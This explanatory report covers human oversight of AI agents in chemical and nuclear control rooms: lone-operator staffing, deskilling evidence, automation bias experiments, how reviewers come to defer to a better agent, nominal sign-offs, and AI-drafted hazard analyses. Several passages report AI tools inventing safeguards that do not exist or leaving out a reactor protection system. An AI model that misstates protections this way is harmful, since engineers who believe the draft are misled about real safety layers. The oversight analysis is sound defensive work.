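Conversation may help operators stay alert on night shifts. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) cites a study in which operators rated how well activities kept them alert between 3:00 and 6:40 in the morning. On a scale up to 100, discussing the weather scored 40, discussing the plant 32, writing up the log 26 and passively watching a stable system 22. These are only the operators' own ratings, but a lone operator loses both kinds of conversation, and the log writing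 too if the agent drafts the log.

A shortage of successors takes longest to appear. If the site loses one first operator a year and has always promoted someone with two years' experience as second operator, the people it has already trained can fill the first vacancies, and the shortage may not start until the third or fourth year. HSE suggests a review six months to a year after a change, which would be too early to reveal the shortage. The company has to plan another way of training successors before it abolishes the second operator post.

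Herrmann also notes that handing a task to AI can create new tasks for people. If the agent flags six log entries a night and each takes five minutes to check, the first operator has an extra half hour of work.

Reassignment can be much less disruptive than removal. If the second operator stays in the control room and spends the 40 minutes on other work that can be interrupted, most of the tasks in the table stay with the same person.

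### Testing competence, workload and emergencies

After reassigning each task, the company has to check that the person now responsible has the skill and time to do it. Average workload is a poor guide to whether they have the time, because two five-minute tasks may have to be done in the same five minutes.

Under the reactor's new temperature limit, an operator has six minutes between the alarm and the trip if the cooling fails, and it takes five minutes to reach and open the standby cooling valve. With two people on shift, one leaves for the valve immediately while the other diagnoses the fault and radios if opening the valve is the wrong remedy. A lone operator who first spends two minutes on the diagnosis opens the valve after seven minutes, when the reactor has already tripped. The plant can therefore no longer claim credit for the operator's response, even though the equipment and alarm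 settings have not changed.

The method that Brabazon and Conlin developed for HSE is designed for cases like this. It tests whether a team can detect a hazardous incident, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time, using the worst cases for both consequences and workload. It does not calculate a minimum number of staff.

The first part has eight decision trees of mostly yes-or-no questions. The first tree covers whether anyone is always in the control room and, if not, how long the operator might be away. If that is longer than the shortest time in which an incident can become unrecoverable, the site has to show how an alarm would reach the operator, whether that route can fail, and whether a reliable backup exists. Our lone operator is away for about ten minutes on a trip to the valve. If an incident in another vessel controlled from the same room could become unrecoverable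 in eight minutes, the arrangement would fail unless the site had something such as a reliable pager with a reliable backup.

The second part rates the organisation on "ladders", whose rungs describe practices from poor to best. The topics include awareness of the plant's condition, teamwork, fatigue, training and willingness to shut the plant down despite the cost. On the training ladder, the bottom rung is informal instruction by colleagues, and an upper rung is regular exercises on major accident scenarios. A site can't skip a rung it only partly meets, even if it meets the ones above. The method gives no total score because good results on one ladder could mask bad results on another.

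For a proposed change, the company rates the existing arrangement, then the new one, and revises the plan until the new rating is at least as good as the old. It repeats the assessment within six months of making the change. A failed assessment doesn't necessarily mean the company needs more people. In this example, a motorised cooling valve that the operator can open from the console would remove the need to walk to it, but the company would still lack a successor.

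Brabazon and Conlin tried the method with HSE inspectors and at several sites, using only a sample of scenarios. The trials showed that people could use it, but did not show that better ratings lead to fewer accidents. That would be hard to show, since accident reports seldom name staffing as a cause. The method has nevertheless lasted. HSE's *Staffing levels* calls it essential guidance, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) adds a ladder for automated plants and reports HSE's view that companies should use the method or something equally effective.

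### Conditions for reversal

HSE advises companies to set criteria for going ahead, start measuring before the change, and be ready to reverse it. For the second operator, the conditions could be:

- For three months the second operator stays on shift but leaves the logs to the agent.
- The post ends only after each first operator has handled the worst scenarios alone in night-time drills, with the agent switched off.
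- The company restores the post if an operator later fails such a drill, if overtime rises by more than 10%, or if inspectors find that operators are skipping plant checks.
- Former second operators work two nights a month in the control room.

The third condition may be impossible to carry out without the last one. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, because skilled staff may have left and taken unwritten knowledge with them. After switching an agent off, a company may need two years to train an operator.

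### How quickly people lose skills

The people who remain may also lose skills they no longer use. Recent evidence for this comes mostly from medicine and short experiments, so it applies to control rooms only by analogy.

The best-known result is from a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez includes in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The study compared 1,443 procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections: the study had only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

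A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
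| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. A moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors extends down to a rate of roughly 23%.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. That is reassuring for a plant that permanently stops using its agent, but less so for one whose agent fails during a shift, because the operator on duty, like the Polish doctors, still normally works with AI.

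Short experiments show a similar effect under better-controlled conditions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a series of randomised experiments with 1,222 participants, people solved arithmetic or reading problems with or without AI. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the AI, and those who had used it did worse and gave up more often than those who had not. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. How people learn also matters. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, initial training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

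An older finding from aviation may be more useful to a control room. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites 2014 research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. By analogy, an operator might still open the cooling valve quickly but take longer to realise that the cooling has failed. Drills should therefore start with unexplained readings, so that the operator has to make the diagnosis. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already encourage or require staff to have practised recently.

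### When the second chair is already empty

All of this assumes that the second operator's post is filled. Many companies struggle to fill such posts, and HSE warns that overloaded staff may omit plant checks or do shift handovers badly. An imperfect agent is an improvement where nobody would otherwise make the check.

Suppose the company can fill the second operator's post on only 60% of nights, and on those nights the operator spots 80% of the problems in the logs. The operator then catches 48% of all problems. An agent that works every night and spots 70% would do better. If the company uses the agent and still fills the post when it can, the two together catch about 84%, provided they miss problems for unrelated reasons.

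Breast screening is the closest tested parallel. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two readers examine each scan, or to AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the readers' workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. This is strong evidence that AI can take over much of a second reader's work. But the second reader of a scan has only one task, and colleagues don't rely on that person for cover during an emergency. The trial therefore supports giving the log review to an agent much more than it supports abolishing the post.

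Older simulator research also offers some support for a smaller crew. In nuclear control-room experiments that Brabazon and Conlin review, an extra person helped when operators had to piece together information from conventional displays, but made little difference when a computerised display did this for them. However, the computerised displays also increased the crews' workload, more so in smaller crews.

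Almost any agent looks good when a company with vacancies compares it with an unfilled post. This comparison is fair for deciding whether to install the agent, but it doesn't show that the resulting arrangement is safe enough. ONR treats persistent staff shortages as a possible sign that a licensee is under-resourcing safety. In Brabazon and Conlin's method, a site already rated below the acceptable line on a ladder has to get above it first, so matching the old rating is not enough. The company in this example can install the agent tonight, but it still has to recruit a second operator or show that one person can handle the cooling failure alone.

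## What human approval contributes and when it fails

Most of the arrangements described so far include a person who approves, refuses or steps in. Companies include this person for several reasons, and an approval that serves one reason may not serve the others.

### Reasons for leaving a decision to a person

| Reason | Example at the reactor | What it serves | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
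| Legal duty | The employer must protect staff from known hazards | Responsibility | No, only a change in the law could |
| Competence requirement | Qualified staff must carry out changes to the trip | Safety | Only if the rule-makers accept software in their place |
| Local knowledge | An operator knows how long it takes to walk to the cooling valve | Safety | Partly, once someone writes it down |
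| Independent check | A second person reads a setpoint before anyone enters it | Safety | Yes, if the replacement is also independent |
| Accountability | A named manager signs the change request | Mainly responsibility | No |

Lawmakers and companies want a responsible party because, after an accident, someone has to compensate the injured, answer to the regulator and put things right. Having a responsible party does not by itself prevent the accident. If a manager signs forty permits without reading them, the fitters are no safer. A range limit in the controller does stop a dangerous typing error, although it cannot be held liable.

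Accountability can still improve safety indirectly by reducing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with simulated flight tasks in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias. Accountability helps only if the person has some means of checking.

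Competence requirements are often specific. The National Law Review lists tasks that people must still do under each of several US workplace rules. For example, under the rule on locking out a machine's energy supply before maintenance, AI may look for missing locks, but people must carry out the periodic inspections and train the staff.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

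- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve every output. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, and it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch.

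Meeting the stop requirement can take more than a stop button. If an agent is adjusting a reactor's setpoints, switching the agent off leaves the reactor running, so the provider also needs a fallback controller.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operators at Yokkaichi seemed unsure of their authority. The organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

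The proposed postponement of these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 is now law, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Many advisory systems may fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, classifies a tool that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage as not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. It classifies a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown as high-risk, but not a tool that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, and a supplier would struggle to tell these two apart.

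As the Commission reasons, a false warning from the outage tool causes no outage, but a missed warning can matter if operators have stopped looking for the problem themselves. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the infrastructure category covers only operators that a government has designated as critical entities. The same AI adviser could therefore fall under Article 14 at one gas network and not at another.

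### The employer's duty in US law

The United States Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021) requires each employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to comply with the safety standards. According to the National Law Review, OSHA has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, so these general duties apply.

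An employer can't pass its safety duties to a vendor or a tool. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails to flag an unusual hazard, such as a crane working in a warehouse. The employer cannot credibly use the lack of an alert as an excuse.

Too many alerts also create a legal risk. If a system repeatedly identifies one area as a fall hazard and the company does nothing, an injured worker's lawyers can use the log as evidence that the company knew. A company that can't deal with an agent's warnings may be in a worse legal position than before it had them. If staff reduce the number of alerts to make them manageable, they need to record why.

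A person does not have to make every decision. Employers have long used automatic trips, which act without human approval, and they remain responsible for them. The National Law Review suggests that people should make the final decision on whether to stop or restart work. This is sensible for restarting, but it would be a mistake to apply it literally to stopping, because a trip that waited for approval would lose its purpose.

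*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attempt to shift responsibility in a case elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

### When an operator's response earns credit

If a company wants to count a person as protection, and not only as the responsible party, it has to meet conditions that engineers developed for alarms. The same conditions are a useful test of an approval step:

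| Condition | Operator who responds to an alarm | Operator who approves an agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | The alarm stands out and stays visible while it is active | The screen shows what the command would change and what is unusual about it |
| Defined action | A written response | Written grounds for refusal |
| Enough time | The operator can finish before the plant reaches the hazard | The plant stays safe while the command waits |
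| Training | Regular timed drills | Drills that include wrong recommendations |
| Independent information | The alarm does not depend on the part that failed | The operator has readings that the agent did not select or process |

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the protection layer as the whole chain from the sensor and alarm, through the operator, to the equipment the operator uses, such as a valve. If the valve sticks, the layer fails even if the operator responds correctly.

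The independence requirement rules out some safeguards that look reasonable. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the Buncefield accident, doesn't let a company claim credit for an alarm from a tank gauge if that gauge's failure started the overfilling. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, applies the same rule to people. If an operator's error started the problem, the company can't claim credit for the same operator correcting it, because the cause of the error, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present.

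Sources differ on how precisely to define the response to an alarm. Industry guidance that HSE cites for safety-related alarms calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant. Bridges prefers a troubleshooting guide, because nobody can predict the exact state of the plant. Such a guide covers the immediate action, how to check whether the alarm is real, how to find the cause, and how to fix or bypass the problem. A fixed response is easier to drill, but a guide makes better use of human judgement. If an alarm has only one right response, an automatic trip could probably carry it out.

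Bridges also says the operator should have more than ten minutes if the work involves going into the plant, or more than five if it can all be done from the control room. The allowed time should be no more than half the time the process takes to reach the hazard. The operator in the earlier example has six minutes to diagnose a cooling failure and open a valve five minutes away, so he or she earns no credit under this standard. The old temperature limit gave 7.5 minutes, which is also too short. These limits are one consultancy's practice, not law, but a company that claims credit with less time should be able to show drill results.

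Bridges suggests that validation may require one drill per operator per alarm per year. With ten operators, a site would need three years without a failure to collect the 30 successes that support a failure probability below 0.1. Drills also tend to make operators look more reliable than they are, because operators may know that one is due. Bridges accepts expert judgement as an alternative after the first year or two, which is practical but gives weaker evidence.

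### Estimating how often an operator will fail

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of an error from a task's features. Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H, one of the simpler methods, for the US nuclear regulator. It starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies each by factors for conditions such as time, stress, complexity and training, then adds the two results.

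In the cooling failure example, the walk leaves the lone operator one minute for diagnosis. The analyst rates this as barely adequate and applies a factor of 10. The time available for the action is about equal to the time it needs, so the analyst applies a factor of 10 there too. High stress doubles both factors. All other conditions are normal.

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2
- Action: 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02
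- Total: 0.22

The operator would fail more than one time in five, which is too often for a tenfold risk reduction. With a motorised valve, the operator is no longer short of time, and the total probability of failure falls to 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.022. The risk reduction cap of 10 for ordinary control systems may still apply, but the company would have a good margin.

The calculation can also account for a misleading AI adviser, because SPAR-H has a factor of 50 for missing or misleading instruments. If the adviser confidently but wrongly reports that the cooling is fine and the analyst applies this factor, the probability that the operator's diagnosis fails becomes 0.02 × 50 = 1. The analyst would then assume that the operator fails whenever the adviser makes this error. This assumption is crude, since an operator with a separate flow meter might notice the error, but it is a reasonable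 starting point if the operator has only the adviser's screen.

The estimates depend heavily on the analyst. If another analyst rates the stress as normal, the estimate for the lone operator falls from 0.22 to 0.11. HSE warns that a similar method, HEART, needs an expert to apply it and is subject to user error. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) object in *Managing the unexpected* that such methods rely on expert assessment and do not provide objective data about the situation at hand. The estimates are more useful for comparing two arrangements, such as a manual and a motorised valve, than for proving that either meets a target.

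### Experiments on people who receive automated advice

Amazu and colleagues studied control-room support with 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The volunteers were split into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI decision support. Each participant faced three faults. The hardest was a cooling problem that came with a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor running without overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could fix the problem.

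*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, reports that the support can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. It also reports that operators may understand less of what is happening in the plant as they come to depend on the system's guidance.

That drawback matters most when the advice is wrong. All three faults in the formaldehyde experiment were in the plant, so the scenarios were a better test of whether advice helps with a real fault than of whether people notice bad advice. Medical studies have tested the second question more directly.

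Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from a language model. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so knowing about AI's weaknesses did not fully protect them from being misled.

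Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
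| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. A company that assigns its newest engineer to check an agent because the job looks easy should expect that engineer to miss many of the agent's errors.

These were short experiments with many planted errors, and the doctors knew that no patient would be harmed, so the percentages won't transfer to a control room. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a qualified person will notice a wrong recommendation just by looking at it.

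### What is left after a review

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets two through, and one who catches 50% lets ten through. The last two rows show an agent that is wrong in 0.2% of cases.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
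| 2% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In protection-layer terms, the better reviewer reduces risk by a factor of 10 and the worse one by a factor of 2. This assumes the errors people miss are no more dangerous than the ones they catch. In practice, a reviewer will easily spot a setpoint of 900 bar but may well miss a setpoint of 9.4 bar that should be 8.4 bar.

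Reviewers may catch a smaller share of agents' errors as agents improve, partly because the errors become rarer and people often miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, is consistent with this.

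A careful reviewer also has a good reason to defer. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of the correct recommendations. With the first agent, the reviewer raises about 20 mistaken objections and 18 justified ones, so an objection is right almost half the time. With the better agent, the reviewer still raises about 20 mistaken objections but only 1.8 justified ones, so an objection is right about 8% of the time. After a few months, the reviewer learns that they are usually wrong when they disagree with the agent, and starts to approve recommendations despite having doubts. Deferring is sensible in each case, but a reviewer who does it routinely no longer catches the agent's errors.

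A company can avoid this by letting the reviewer ask for another measurement or send someone to look, so that they don't have to choose between the agent's judgement and their own. Mistaken objections then cause some delay, but reviewers don't drop the justified ones.

A better agent is still worth using even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. If the reviewer caught nothing, two errors would remain, the same number as with the first agent and a 90% catch rate. The danger comes when the company still assumes that review cuts errors tenfold, though it no longer does, and removes other protection because of that assumption.

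The company can measure the reviewer's catch rate by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations, with a conventional program that stops them from reaching the plant. This also means the reviewer sees errors more often. But small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 inserted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The inserted errors also need to resemble the agent's real ones, or the reviewer will learn to recognise the fakes.

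### Designs that strengthen a review

One option is to have the person judge before seeing the agent's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Among 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

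Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Having people judge first suits a plant where a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences and there is time for two opinions, but it makes little sense when the AI adviser's main benefit is speed.

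Reviewers need independent data to catch some errors, however carefully they check. Li and colleagues show that if a correct run and a faulty run leave the same record, no checker who sees only the record can judge both correctly. For example, an agent might report, based on the maintenance log, that a fitter tested relief valve 12. The log would look the same if the fitter had tested valve 21 and written down the wrong number. Any number of reviewers could read the log and approve the report, but someone who looks at the tag on the valve can find the mistake.

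Designers therefore need to ask where each piece of information on the reviewer's screen comes from. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes a control room that has video cameras as well as the AI's forecast. The control room also displays hydrogen sensor readings, but the forecast uses those same readings, so a faulty sensor could make both wrong.

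Requiring reviewers to state a reason adds little work, but its value depends on what they must enter. Reviewers will soon fill an empty box with "checked, OK". A better form requires something they can supply only by checking, such as the current reading on a gauge that the agent does not use. A program can then compare the entry with the live value. The accountability experiment gives some support for making people justify their decisions, but it did not test a form like this.

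Reviewing fewer cases probably offers the largest gain. Suppose the company spends 50 hours reviewing all 1,000 recommendations, or three minutes on each, and catches half of the 20 errors. Five of the 20 could injure someone, and all five are among the 100 recommendations that affect pressure limits or isolations. At a 50% catch rate, an average of 2.5 dangerous errors get through. If the reviewer instead spends the same 50 hours on those 100 recommendations, or half an hour on each, and catches 90% of the dangerous errors, the average falls to 0.5. All 15 minor errors then get through, compared with 7.5 before, so the company must be able to tolerate them.

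Somebody has to choose the 100 cases, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide because the agent may be confident when it makes its worst errors. A fixed rule based on consequences is safer, such as sending every recommendation that affects an isolation to a person.

For an agent that works through a long task, the question becomes how many steps it may take between checks. Li and colleagues give a formula. If each step is right with a probability of at least p, provided that the earlier ones were right, and the company wants a probability of at least τ that the whole stretch is correct, the longest stretch is

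L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, the agent may take ten steps. This limit treats all steps as equally serious, so the company also needs a check before any step it can't undo, even if that is the second step.

### Whether a nominal sign-off adds anything

Some critics argue that adding a person at the end of an agent's work is useless, however conscientious the person is. Davidovic (2026) makes this argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* about agents that combine battlefield data. Such an agent decides which sensors to consult, when it has enough information and when to ask a person. It also interprets conflicting reports, for instance by treating a radar speed of 45 mph and a camera speed of 38 mph as readings of the same vehicle. By the time an officer sees the result, the agent has made many of the important judgements. Davidovic concludes that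 militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents where lives are at stake.

The same thing could happen at the reactor. Two pressure transmitters read 8.4 and 9.3 bar. The agent decides that the second is faulty, discards its reading, and recommends a higher feed rate, giving the pressure as 8.4 bar. The operator sees a normal pressure and a sensible recommendation, and approves. If the true pressure is 9.3 bar, the approval has added nothing to safety. It may even have done harm if the company installed the agent only because a person would be checking it.

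The reply is that this is an argument against a poor approval step, since the operator could have caught the error if the screen had shown both readings and a rule had required investigating any difference above 0.5 bar. Li and colleagues similarly hold that whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act. They also point out that people can exercise judgement earlier. For example, an engineer can set limits on the feed rate before the agent starts, and a conventional program can apply those limits to every command.

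That reply works well for a plant, where engineers know most of the important measurements in advance and the trip still acts if the operator approves a bad command. It works less well for the open-ended interpretation that Davidovic describes, because nobody can list beforehand which discarded details will matter. Showing the officer everything would bring back the overload the agent was meant to relieve.

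A nominal sign-off deserves no safety credit, and a company should enter its probability of failure as 1 in a layer of protection analysis. The signature may still be worth having, because it records who authorised the action and gives that person a chance to refuse. But if the company needs a working check, it has to give the approver the readings, time and authority to catch and stop an error, or instead provide a limit or trip that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error.

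## Using AI to produce safety analyses, documents and software

A trip protects people only if someone has identified the hazard, set the right limit and programmed the trip correctly. AI can help with all three tasks, and a mistake it makes in any of them can contribute to an accident even if the AI is not connected to the plant.

An AI-generated hazard analysis can omit a hazard. If the analysis for a reactor leaves out loss of cooling, nobody will specify a high-temperature trip to protect against it.

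An AI tool can write a wrong limit into a safety document. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a tool built on GPT-4o to draft a chapter of safety documentation for a US test facility for small nuclear reactors. The design document allowed the containment building to leak 5,500 cubic centimetres per second in a pressure test, but the tool wrote 10,500. Staff who tested the building against that figure could pass it even if it leaked nearly twice as much as the design allowed.

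AI can also introduce a fault into safety software. Suppose a program should trip a reactor when either of two pressure transmitters reads 10 bar, but the AI wrote it to trip when their average reaches 10 bar. If one transmitter sticks at 6 bar, the program will not trip the reactor until the other reads 14 bar.

These are all systematic failures. They can go unnoticed for years until the plant needs the protection, and switching off the AI at that point does not correct them.

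### Where a language model fits into a HAZOP

Elhosary and Moselhi, in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*, call the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) the most widely used hazard analysis technique in the process industry. A team divides the design into small sections called nodes, such as a vessel and its pipes, and states what each is supposed to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each sensible combination, called a deviation, the team works out the possible causes and consequences, which safeguards exist and whether the plant needs more.

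One row for the reactor with the standby cooling valve might read:

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling circuit | No flow | Cooling pump stops | Temperature rises by 2 °C a minute; the vessel may burst | Alarm at 158 °C, after which the operator opens the standby valve; trip at 170 °C | Fit a motor to the standby valve |

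A language model can propose an entry for every column of a HAZOP worksheet. Deviations are the easiest, since even a conventional program can generate them by combining a fixed list of guide words with a fixed list of process parameters. Textbooks and earlier studies describe the usual causes and consequences for common equipment. Safeguards are harder, because the model has to know what the plant has installed and whether it would work in the situation described. The worksheet doesn't show whether an alarm and a trip share a transmitter, or that an operator needs five minutes to reach and open a valve.

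Asking a chatbot to "list hazards" skips most of this structure. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. The Norwegian energy company Equinor uses a more structured approach, described in its *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*. Engineers or an agent extract the nodes and safeguards from plant documents. Software then simulates failures such as lost cooling on a copy of a process model and writes the HAZOP rows. The consequence column can therefore draw on a calculation as well as a language model's general knowledge. A HAZOP team still has to verify the node boundaries, the causes, the independence of the safeguards and the final risk ranking.

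*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that drafts about 200 rows in 20 minutes. A team that spent five minutes reviewing each row would need nearly 17 hours, so a faster model would save almost no additional time.

### How the drafts compare with experts' work

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, at least 21 would have been invalid.

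The two results can differ so much because a similarity score mostly reflects wording. "Loss of cooling raises the pressure" and "loss of cooling lowers the pressure" have opposite meanings but differ by one word. Topcu and Husain (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, had the same difficulty with other engineering documents. When the AI was prompted carefully, their text-comparison algorithms could not tell its documents from an expert's, although the AI documents had serious weaknesses.

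Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly suggested procedural safeguards. Procedures such as regular inspection are useful but seldom qualify as protection layers.

Newer models are probably better than these four. When Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the nuclear task to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both stated the leak limit correctly. But GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, while Claude described in detail how it works. GPT-5.2 still got full marks for factual correctness, so a reviewer who checked its statements one by one would not have found the omission. This comparison covered only one section of one chapter, for a hypothetical reactor. Nuclear safety analysts accepted even the GPT-4o tool's chapter as a first draft, and the project team expects such tools to halve the writing effort.

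A draft can also describe protection that doesn't exist. When the team let the GPT-4o tool use loosely related source passages, it added features such as backup equipment and a secondary control centre. These are common at nuclear sites, but this project's documents gave no clear basis for them. An analyst who believed the draft might count them as safeguards in the safety analysis.

The largest of these comparisons, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 automotive hazard analyses by certified engineers and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case the car produces unintended drive force, while the road, weather, traffic and speeds vary. The model describes what could happen and who is at risk, then rates the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into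 an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or into QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk but were much worse at the ratings. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple rule-based program beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on that measure, and 13 on controllability.

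For safety, the most important error is rating a case as QM when the experts gave it an ASIL, because the function would then lose its special safety requirements:

| Experts' rating | Rated QM, with worked examples only | Rated QM, when also told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A, B or C | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| ASIL C alone | 10.8% | 39.2% |

The models underrated risks far more often when asked to write out their reasoning. A safety engineer who asks a model to explain its rating may therefore get an answer that is more persuasive but more likely to be wrong.

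The low ASIL score also reflects errors that overstate the risk. In one example, a model underestimated how easily a driver could avoid someone crossing 33 metres ahead, and assigned ASIL D where the experts had assigned B. That error would cost the manufacturer money but would not endanger anyone. The test supplied the malfunction, so it can't show whether a model would have identified it.

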